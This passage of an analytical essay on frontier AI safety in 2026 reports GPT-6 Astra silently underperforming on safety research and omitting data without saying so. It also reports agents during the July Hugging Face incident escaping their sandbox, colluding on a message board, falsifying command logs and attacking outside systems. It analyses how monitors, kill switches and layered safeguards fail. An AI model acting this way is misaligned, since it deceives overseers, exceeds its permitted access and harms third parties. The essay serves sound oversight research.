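A monitor that looked for a stated decision to withhold help would have accounted for only 0.3 points of the gap. Ethical doubt in the reasoning was also a clue, but an unreliable one. In employees' ordinary use of Astra, 7.9% of chains of thought for safety-related tasks expressed ethical doubt, while Astra stated a decision to withhold help without telling the user in only 0.25% of safety requests. If these figures cover comparable tasks, a monitor that flagged every doubt would raise about 30 alarms for each openly stated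 case. Some of the other alarms might involve silent underperformance, but an investigator could not easily tell which. The experiment also does not prove that doubt caused the poor work, because removing the doubtful runs may have removed the tasks that sounded most dangerous.

OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Much safety research looks harmful out of context, such as training a model to avoid detection so that researchers can improve a monitor. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. An OpenAI employee known as roon argued that the model was uncomfortable with such work and was not trying to thwart alignment research. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would simply say that it did not want to help.

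Both points can be right. The motive affects how worried we should be about the model's future behaviour. Whatever the motive, a researcher who receives work that a model has weakened without saying so may wrongly conclude that a promising safety method does not work, or that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In one case, someone asked Astra to export data that included a grader's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

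OpenAI searched a large number of chains of thought and found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, or hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release. This is weak evidence that Astra did neither, because the chains of thought in most of the affected runs did not show a decision to underperform either. OpenAI accepts that it cannot fully rule out motives that the model did not write down.

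The gap was almost zero at the start of Astra's RL training and grew to 6 points by the end. OpenAI found that, in one test, one of its graders rated covertly reducing help favourably compared with openly refusing or doing the complete work. It also found a set of training examples that made models more likely to invent permission limits. When OpenAI subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model's weights, the gap disappeared. Neither finding establishes the cause, because the subtraction is not part of normal training and OpenAI could not show that the examples alone would produce the behaviour.

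Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, sees the case as an example of how misalignment may become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms. A grader that penalizes open refusals and obvious cheating but cannot detect quiet underperformance would make this outcome more likely, much as the penalty on admitted fakes did in the coding example. People discovered the problem here because their work was going badly, and a controlled comparison confirmed it. Such a comparison does not depend on what the model writes, but someone first has to suspect that the model performs differently on two particular kinds of task.

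### How much should developers rely on monitoring?

OpenAI says the model's own alignment is the main protection against harm in a large public release, while monitoring provides visibility and an extra layer of protection. On this view, the decline in monitorability is serious but does not make Astra unsafe to release, because Astra misbehaves less than Sol did. Monitoring is also still useful, because monitors with access to the model's actions can catch most of the severe behaviour that OpenAI tests for, and even imperfect chains of thought can help people reconstruct what an agent did and why.

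Transformer argues that OpenAI relies on monitoring more heavily than this description suggests, and calls the launch of Astra irresponsible. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, called CoT monitoring a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment and said it "has no good substitute now". OpenAI also relied partly on such monitors to compare Astra with Sol, and they may miss more of Astra's failures than Sol's. Yet OpenAI says weaker monitoring is acceptable because Astra is better aligned.

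The circularity is only partial. Several of Astra's best results, such as never attacking the forbidden service in the hacking test, come from records of its actions and do not depend on what it wrote. The circularity affects evidence of honesty and full effort much more, because dishonesty and withheld effort leave few traces in a log. A monitor's alarm is useful evidence whenever someone can confirm it, but the absence of an alarm should count for much less when the monitor has missed that kind of failure before.

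OpenAI is looking for other sources of evidence, including monitors that read activations and training that encourages models to confess to misbehaviour. At Astra's launch, Pachocki promised that the company would not let its ability to monitor alignment fall below a certain level, and would "withhold scaling" until it regained enough confidence. OpenAI did not say what that level was, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra is to it or whether a later model has fallen below it. The company could publish a limit such as a minimum recall for each serious kind of misbehaviour.

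## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face incident show about models run without production safeguards?

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, when some of the agents got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

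The agents were running without OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI had turned off the cyber classifiers to measure how well the models could hack. The sandbox and the agents' own training were almost the only things left to keep them from attacking other people's systems.

### Two models, one of them released

An internal research prototype drove most of the attack. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, but never meant to release it. Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol to customers that same month, so unfinished alignment of the prototype is probably not the whole explanation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, which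 would be roughly 35 of the 700.

Sol's agents mostly followed the prototype's lead. One repeated an attack that the prototype had worked out, and another copied private data into a public dataset. Nobody has shown that Sol would have started the break-in by itself, but its results in OpenAI's later hacking test show that it could act outside its scope without the prototype's example.

A third model appeared on 19 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. Its agents regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Unfinished training of one prototype therefore cannot fully explain the incident.

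### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning runs in May and June. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and also earned a reward. In both cases the grader rewarded the result without penalizing how the agent achieved it, as with the coding agent's faked repairs.

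Other tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May, an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents had no internet access, and it tried to break out but failed. Four days later, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in a shared system asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the system gradually became a message board, which OpenAI had not intended.

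After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the prototype. Agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents used a collaboration tool to divide up work.

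One would expect this pattern if a grader kept rewarding a behaviour that was rare at first, but the evidence is only a correlation. A model also becomes more skilled during training, and a more skilled agent may probe more because it sees more ways to do so. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and compare the two models. OpenAI says only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed" to what the prototype did later.

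### Tasks that no model had solved

Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, though an unsolved task may just be very hard. The estimate can be higher than 22% if models solved some of these tasks in unintended ways, which OpenAI's grader would have accepted.

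Longer reasoning made the problem worse. To find the upper limit of their abilities, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to end up on the message board. They rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, and OpenAI's version of the grader would have passed those answers without checking how the agents had found them. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would make this check, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

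### What the outside investigators found

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it.

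Contact with other agents seems to have mattered a great deal, which is a problem for estimating risk by counting failures. The 3/*n* bound assumes that no run affects another, but here one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others, and each agent that joined gave the next one a reason to join. A developer that tested agents one at a time might see very few failures and badly underestimate the risk of the same agents acting together.

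The investigators found that agents often recognized that they were outside their task. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it." Some did observe limits. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, although both were using a computer that agents had already broken into. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

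More training on what the rules are would therefore probably not have been enough. The agents could often state the relevant rule, but they gave it too little weight against finishing the task or helping one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the grader worked. Training agents to collaborate might explain that, but a desire to score well on one's own task doesn't.

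The two reports differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes that they were looking for solutions to copy, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the grader, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. It still affects the remedy, because if METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would have removed only the less common motive.

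OpenAI's and METR's accounts conflict more directly over the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own work. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found false command results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These were small, obvious experiments, and the same transcripts showed the agents preparing them. OpenAI may mean that anyone reading a whole log could still tell what had happened. But a monitor that accepted the false results would have been wrong about them, even if only in small ways.

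METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The investigators say that Sol had taken part in the attack and that they could not rule out that it misled them.

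They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether safeguards would have prevented it. METR had earlier called for independent investigators to examine root causes and planned fixes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's account for both subjects.

### Would production safeguards have stopped it?

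OpenAI makes three main claims about the missing safeguards:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's claim | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Production system prompt and harness | Attacks on systems outside the task can fall more than 100-fold | The rates before and after |
| Automatic review | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | How many runs OpenAI tested, and how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged |
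| Monitoring introduced later | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in | How many false alarms it would have raised |

OpenAI calls the results for the first two preliminary. All three results are about what would have happened, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

The 100-fold figure compares the production setup with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses in research. The wording "can fall" suggests a favourable case rather than an average. In simulated office work, written instructions about when to ask for approval cut Sol's unauthorized transactions only about fivefold. The two tests measure different things, but the gap between their results is a reason not to expect a 100-fold improvement everywhere.

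Even a reduction that large might not have been enough at this scale. Suppose that 48% of 20,000 agents would attack a system outside their task, the rate for Sol in OpenAI's later test. A 100-fold reduction would cut the number from 9,600 to 96. With so few, a message board might never have become active, so the benefit could be greater than 100-fold. But one successful agent could have shared its access with all the others.

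The value of automatic review depends heavily on whether a flag leads to the run being stopped. Suppose an attack needs five dangerous steps, and the reviewer blocks 90% of attempts at each. The chance that all five get through on the first try is 1 in 100,000. If the agent can try each step up to 20 times, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance rises to about 52%. The agents in this incident were unusually persistent and told each other what worked. Flagging most of their actions would have reliably protected Hugging Face only if a person or program had also responded to the flags by stopping the runs.

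The claim about monitoring benefits most from hindsight. OpenAI improved the monitors used in its retrospective review to recognize the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If its current system includes those improvements, the July incident is not a fully independent test of it. The July agents' reasoning was also easy to read. METR found that they did not seem interested in hiding it, even while trying to falsify the record of their actions. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing, so a system that would have caught the prototype might do worse with later models.

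OpenAI adds that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. They almost certainly would have, but this would not have helped much. ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so the classifiers would have blocked the assigned work along with the attack, and OpenAI would have learned little about what its models could do.

Other safeguards don't have this problem. An evaluation can measure how well an agent attacks its assigned target while a system prompt tells the agent to leave everything else alone and a monitor watches for contact with other systems. These measures might lower the agent's score a little, since an agent trying to stay within limits may give up sooner. But OpenAI could have let the models hack, as the evaluation's purpose required, without leaving them so free to choose their targets.

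### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before July:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and exploring the internal network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
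| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared system | OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual activity in internal accounts | OpenAI began to stop the evaluation and connected its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so detection had worked, at least in part. But the people who saw the evidence did not stop the runs, and some of what they knew did not reach the people in charge. A system that gives one day's warning would not have helped if staff had responded in the same way.

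OpenAI responded much more seriously on 5 July, but it treated the episode mainly as a software flaw. It closed the route the agents had used, removed the credentials they had shared and reported the flaw to the software's developer. These steps did not change the agents' inclination to look for such routes. By early on 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed, agents had found another way onto the internet.

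Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the staff too harshly. Agents leaving each other notes in a storage system may have looked like an oddity, and large research systems probably produce many odd alerts. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its later rule addresses this mistake by requiring staff to pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the evaluation if the alert had counted as serious.

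### Containment failed again in September

OpenAI restricted internet access and strengthened the isolation of its research systems after July. Researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

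This time OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had contained the incident. Its response had clearly improved since June, when staff traced the alert to an evaluation's agents but let the evaluation continue. The evidence that containment had improved is weaker, because a single wrong setting was enough to defeat it. OpenAI had warned in August that agents might find and exploit one misconfiguration in an otherwise well-protected system.

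During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. According to the company, none of the escape routes was both easy to use and possible to hide from its monitors. This is useful evidence that the monitors work, but it doesn't show whether a determined agent could find a difficult route and hide its escape.

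The July incident was evidently not the only time OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits. By late October, after a wider review of its models' activity, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these cases may have been minor. An attack on the scale of July's may still be rare, and OpenAI's technical report had called that incident "an outlier scenario", the product of a rare combination of events.

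METR and Redwood Research also reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Such weaknesses matter to the claim that better monitoring would have given a day's warning in July, which assumes the agents would not have interfered with the monitor. Those agents had already tried to falsify their own records to get past a grader, and they would have had a similar reason to interfere with a monitor that could stop their work.

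## What would a full stack of safeguards have to include?

Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents exploring its internal network, but nobody stopped the evaluation. A developer can be good at detecting problems and still fail to stop them. A full stack of safeguards has to perform six functions: make harmful action less likely, limit what the model can reach, block dangerous actions, detect what gets through, stop the model, and repair the cause.

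OpenAI's November policy post groups its protections into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. These match the first four functions. OpenAI also has ways to stop a model and repair the cause of a problem, but these have no layer of their own, so they are easy to overlook. Before the break-in, OpenAI's response went wrong in these two functions.

### How the stack changes between stages

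OpenAI relies mostly on containment while a model is in research and more on alignment once people use it, because a sandbox protects people by limiting the model's access, and the model needs some of that access to be useful to employees and customers. In research, the coding agent can practise on a copy of the payments program that isn't connected to any real systems. An employee who wants it to fix the real program has to give it access to the real repository, so alignment and system-level controls have to make up for the lost isolation. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

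Internal deployment carries risks even though only staff use the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions that lack the released model's guardrails. An insider could misuse these versions, and outsiders might gain access to them. According to IT之家, OpenAI focuses at this stage on preventing models from getting around security restrictions, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorized destinations.

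The table shows what each function needs at each stage, based mainly on OpenAI's practice in late 2026.

| Function | Research | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make harmful action less likely | Alignment training, with tests throughout the run | Alignment good enough for access to real systems | Alignment as the main protection, for a much wider range of users |
| Limit what the model can reach | Sandboxes, virtual machines and no live internet | Limited permissions for code, messages and infrastructure | Sandboxes and permissions that the user can extend |
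| Block dangerous actions | Blocks on anything outside the assigned target | Automatic review of commands | Classifiers, automatic review and user confirmation |
| Detect what gets through | Monitoring of all frontier RL runs and evaluations | Monitoring of all use with tools | Monitoring in most settings |
| Stop the model | Control Room | A monitor that can pause the session | Systems that take a model out of service |
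| Repair the cause | Corrected graders and tasks, then retraining | Withdrawal of access until the model passes new tests | A restricted or withdrawn release, then retraining |

### Preventing harm

Alignment training is the only one of these safeguards that changes what the model tries to do. Researchers must do it before anyone relies on the model. There is good evidence that it helps. For example, serious flags halved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* warns against assuming "alignment by default" in future systems.

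Limiting access doesn't require judging what the model intends. If the coding agent has no route to the other team's database, it cannot damage the database by mistake or on purpose. After July, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines (simulated computers) that separate its work from the real computer, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Security engineers have to set up these barriers before a run starts, and software then enforces them.

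The barriers are much more useful if they do not all fail together. In August, OpenAI described network controls designed so that one compromised job or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, permissions that stay in force even when nobody needs them. A month later, a single configuration error still gave a research model limited internet access.

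OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the system by trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This tests the barriers far better than reviewing their design, though it reveals only the weaknesses that current models can find.

Strict isolation also delays work. In August, OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to stricter environments. It moved safety and alignment work first because a long delay would have slowed the research needed to make the models safer.

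Blocking safeguards act on what the model attempts with the access it still has. A classifier or automatic reviewer judges the attempt, and the surrounding software has to refuse the command or withhold the answer. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 caught about 81% of difficult cybersecurity cases and missed the rest.

### Detecting misbehaviour

When a dangerous action gets past the first three functions, a monitor has to detect it and a person has to take the alert seriously. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring, followed by a human response.

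The first layer consists of activation probes. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear to the next layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This lets the company estimate what the probes miss. If reviewers found three real problems in the sample, the best estimate would be that the probes had missed about 60. The sample also catches some persistent misbehaviour, because an agent with a 5% chance of being sampled each time it misbehaves has about a 90% chance of being sampled at least once over 45 separate occasions. Frontier RL runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer.

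OpenAI has reported two encouraging results for the whole system. When it replayed the records of the July incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. In September, the live system flagged the research model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is better evidence because OpenAI had not adjusted the monitor with knowledge of that incident.

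Both cases involved agents crossing a clear boundary. The same speed would be much harder to achieve for quiet underperformance.

### Control Room and the 35-second limit

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describe how it works:

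1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. If the job runs an agent, it must be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. The job attaches its identifier to every request for output from a model.
3. Before answering, the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
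4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine produces no more output for it.

OpenAI put this check in the inference engine because researchers write their own job code and change it often. A stop button in that code might work in one experiment and fail in the next. Control Room also "fails closed", meaning the engines deny all requests if Control Room becomes unavailable. An outage would interrupt the research that depends on it, but would not leave agents running without a way to stop them.

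The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that the company defines the 35-second limit as the maximum time between Control Room receiving an instruction and "the moment when further progress is no longer possible". OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache that helps the system handle large numbers of requests. An engine presumably reuses a recent permission for a short time instead of requesting a new one. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

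CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to stop the job. Suppose a monitor takes 15 minutes to flag an agent, as in September, and staff then use the full 30 minutes OpenAI allows to rule out a false alarm. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 270 commands before the decision and three or four after it. In that case, a faster decision would reduce the total far more than eliminating the 35-second delay.

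A developer can save most of that time by letting the monitor pause the job first and having a person review it afterwards. OpenAI's guidelines for RL training recommend an alert that does this, according to The Indian Express. False alarms would often be acceptable in research. If a monitor paused 20 harmless runs a day for half an hour each, the developer would lose ten hours of run time a day, which is little for a company with thousands of jobs. Customers would be far less willing to accept such interruptions.

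Control Room cuts off the model's output but does not shut down the research job's own code. Programs the agent has already started may also keep running. For example, if the coding agent had launched a script that deleted records one by one, the sandbox or operating system might have to stop it.

OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room. According to CIOL, OpenAI also has not reported how often it has used the system to stop jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The design is a sensible response to what went wrong in June, but there is no public record yet of how well it works in an emergency.

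### Repairing the cause

Stopping a model does not remove the tendency that caused the problem. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the route its agents had used, and they soon found another. A complete repair might require changing the grader that rewarded the behaviour, the instructions that did not rule it out, or the permissions that made it possible. Security staff can close a route by themselves, but researchers have to correct the training, and someone with authority over both groups has to keep the model out of use until they finish.

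OpenAI did this more thoroughly with the long-running model it withdrew from internal use in 2026. Before restoring access, it improved the model and tested it against the model's earlier failures. Such tests help only if they cover the general tendency behind those failures. An agent could learn to avoid one website and still look for a way onto the internet whenever a task seems to require it.

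Investigators also need reliable records. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can change them later. This guards against accidental edits by staff and tampering by agents, which is a realistic concern because the agents in July tried to falsify records of their work.

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September OpenAI began to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Such a process might have alerted senior staff to the agents' message board in May.

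### What the developers document

OpenAI has published information about all six functions, but its coverage is uneven. The September training guidelines do not apply to internal or external deployment, and the 35-second limit applies only to research. Raj reports that OpenAI's public service is more centralized and already has systems for taking a model out of service, but gives no stopping time for them. The most detailed public information about stopping a model therefore covers the research stage, when the fewest people can use it.

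Anthropic's changes in August 2026 included halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Pausing a whole area of work gives staff time to repair the cause, but it does not show how quickly Anthropic could end one dangerous run while others continued. The company has documented the first function in more depth, notably in system cards that combine behavioural tests with evidence from its models' activations.

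Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Training and better oversight should produce an aligned model, while monitoring and access controls should limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. The paper is a research agenda that explains what safeguards should achieve rather than how staff operate them day to day, so it contains nothing closely comparable to OpenAI's account of who receives an alert or how fast a job stops. It also predates the incidents that led OpenAI to publish those details.

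Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give them access similar to that of employees. OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four organizations, in November, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the pledge. Under one agreement, Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards.

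### The arithmetic of layering

Adding layers can reduce risk enormously if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful attempts. The second misses 10% of what gets past the first, and the third misses 10% of what remains, so all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases some shared cause defeats all three at once. In the other 98%, they fail independently as before. The total becomes

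0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1%.

The shared cause affects only one attempt in 50, but it makes the stack about 21 times worse. It also changes which improvements are worth making:

| Stack | Attempts that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One layer | 1,000 |
| Three independent layers | 10 |
| Three layers with a 2% shared cause | about 210 |
| Four layers, all defeated by the same cause | about 201 |
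| Three layers with a 1% shared cause | about 110 |
| Three layers as above with a 2% shared cause, plus a fourth that it does not affect | about 21 |

A fourth layer of the same kind prevents only nine more failures in 10,000 attempts. One with different weaknesses prevents about 190, even though it also misses 10% of the attempts that reach it. A developer should therefore care more about how its safeguards differ than about how many it has.

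The developer has to test the stack as a whole, because testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the shared cause. Each safeguard would still appear to catch roughly nine attempts in ten. By the 3/*n* bound, the developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts, with none getting through, to show with 95% confidence that the stack misses no more than 0.1% of attempts. The attempts would also have to resemble the ones a real agent would make.

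### What could defeat several layers at once

OpenAI's decision to run the July evaluation without its production safeguards is the clearest example so far of several layers being missing for the same reason. Their individual miss rates no longer mattered because the layers were not in place. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring separate approval to remove each safeguard, along with a stated replacement.

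Using the same family of models for several jobs is another possible shared cause of failure. OpenAI uses models to investigate other models and expects them soon to do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Models that learned from similar data and graders may have similar blind spots. If the coding agent reasons that an emergency justifies using a colleague's password, a closely related reviewer model may accept the same reasoning. Transformer raises the more serious possibility that a capable model sabotages the code researchers use to develop and test its successors, which could weaken both their training and the tests meant to reveal the problem.

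Using a different model as the reviewer would help, but a weaker or less familiar one might not understand the agent's work as well. OpenAI already uses separate investigators for security and alignment. They answer different questions, but they could still share weaknesses if they are built on the same model.

Layers can also depend on the same evidence. A reviewer, an investigative agent and a person may all read the same transcript, and if the monitored agent leaves out its real reason for acting, all three could reach the same wrong conclusion. A sandbox would still work because its limits don't depend on the agent's reason. Activation probes might also detect something the transcript leaves out.

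Shared infrastructure creates a similar problem. Control Room fails closed, meaning it blocks jobs during an outage, but that does not help if the service keeps running and wrongly approves a job. It also cannot stop a copy of the model running on an engine that never checks with it. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in 2025 that much safety work happens in software and "assumes that your hardware is secure". He called for shutdown mechanisms built into the hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. These would add a layer with different weaknesses, as long as the same compromised software could not switch them off.

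### Can layers make up for doubtful alignment?

The case for layering safeguards does not require any of them to be perfect, because a serious attack usually takes many steps and the defenders may need to catch only one. Some safeguards, such as cutting off network access, work even against a badly misaligned model. Each failure the developer catches also provides material for better training, so layers can improve alignment as well as compensate for its absence. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is aligned, and a developer that waited for proof might never learn how its models fail in practice.

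More capable models can strengthen the defence too. OpenAI hopes models will take over enough security work for its safeguards to "scale with model capability". In July, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, whereas in September OpenAI's monitor flagged a breach within 15 minutes. This change suggests that defences can improve quickly when a company prioritises them.

thezvi accepts that layers are useful but rejects them as a lasting answer to misalignment. Writing about the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew, he argues that a developer cannot keep relying on catching a model's attempts to escape while the model gets better at escaping. If a model keeps trying to get around its restrictions, he thinks the developer should remove it from use, as an employer would dismiss a person who behaved that way. In his view, testing and improving a system step by step can work if it leads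 developers to the underlying problem, but not if they only patch each new symptom.

The arithmetic supports his concern. The 10% miss rate in the example applies to one model facing one set of safeguards. If a more capable model raised it to 30% at every layer, the share of attempts that got through would rise 27-fold, from 0.1% to 2.7%. Greater capability can thus in effect be a shared cause of failure, even when the layers have no other. A persistent agent can also learn from each refusal and look for an approach that every layer misses, rather than choosing its attempts at random.

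thezvi adds that the escapes people know about may be the easy ones to notice. The models had mostly escaped in order to finish their tasks or report that they had finished, which drew attention to what they had done. A model with a reason to stay quiet would not necessarily reveal itself in this way.

Much of the dispute is about whether safeguards improve as fast as the models they contain, and the record is mixed. OpenAI detected the September escape far sooner than it responded to the July one, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and no monitor caught it quietly underperforming on safety research. Layered safeguards can reasonably make up for some doubt about alignment when the developer has tested them against the model in question and a failure would do limited harm. The case for relying on them is much weaker if the model may be able to hide its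 failures or if a single failure could do irreversible harm.

OpenAI now accepts that safeguards may not be enough at every level of capability. In an essay published on 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company proposed limits on how smart AI systems become relative to people. These limits could change as confidence in safety methods grows. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

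## Can a safety case replace a certificate of alignment?

OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold, but no proof can yet show this for a frontier model. No theorem shows that a nuclear power station is safe either, so British operators have long had to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

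### The parts of a safety case

In 2024 several researchers proposed using safety cases for frontier AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe four components:

- The claim, or objective, defines what "safe enough" means.
- The evidence includes test results, expert reviews and proofs.
- The argument explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient to support the claim.
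- The context specifies which system the case covers, who can use it, and which safeguards must be in place.

The reader of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer therefore has to explain why the tests it has run and the good practices it has followed make the remaining risk acceptable, not just list them.

A certificate guarantees that a property holds if certain assumptions are true. A safety case also needs an argument that the assumptions are true, which can rely on evidence that makes them likely without proving them. A safety case can therefore cover much more than a certificate, but its conclusion is less certain.

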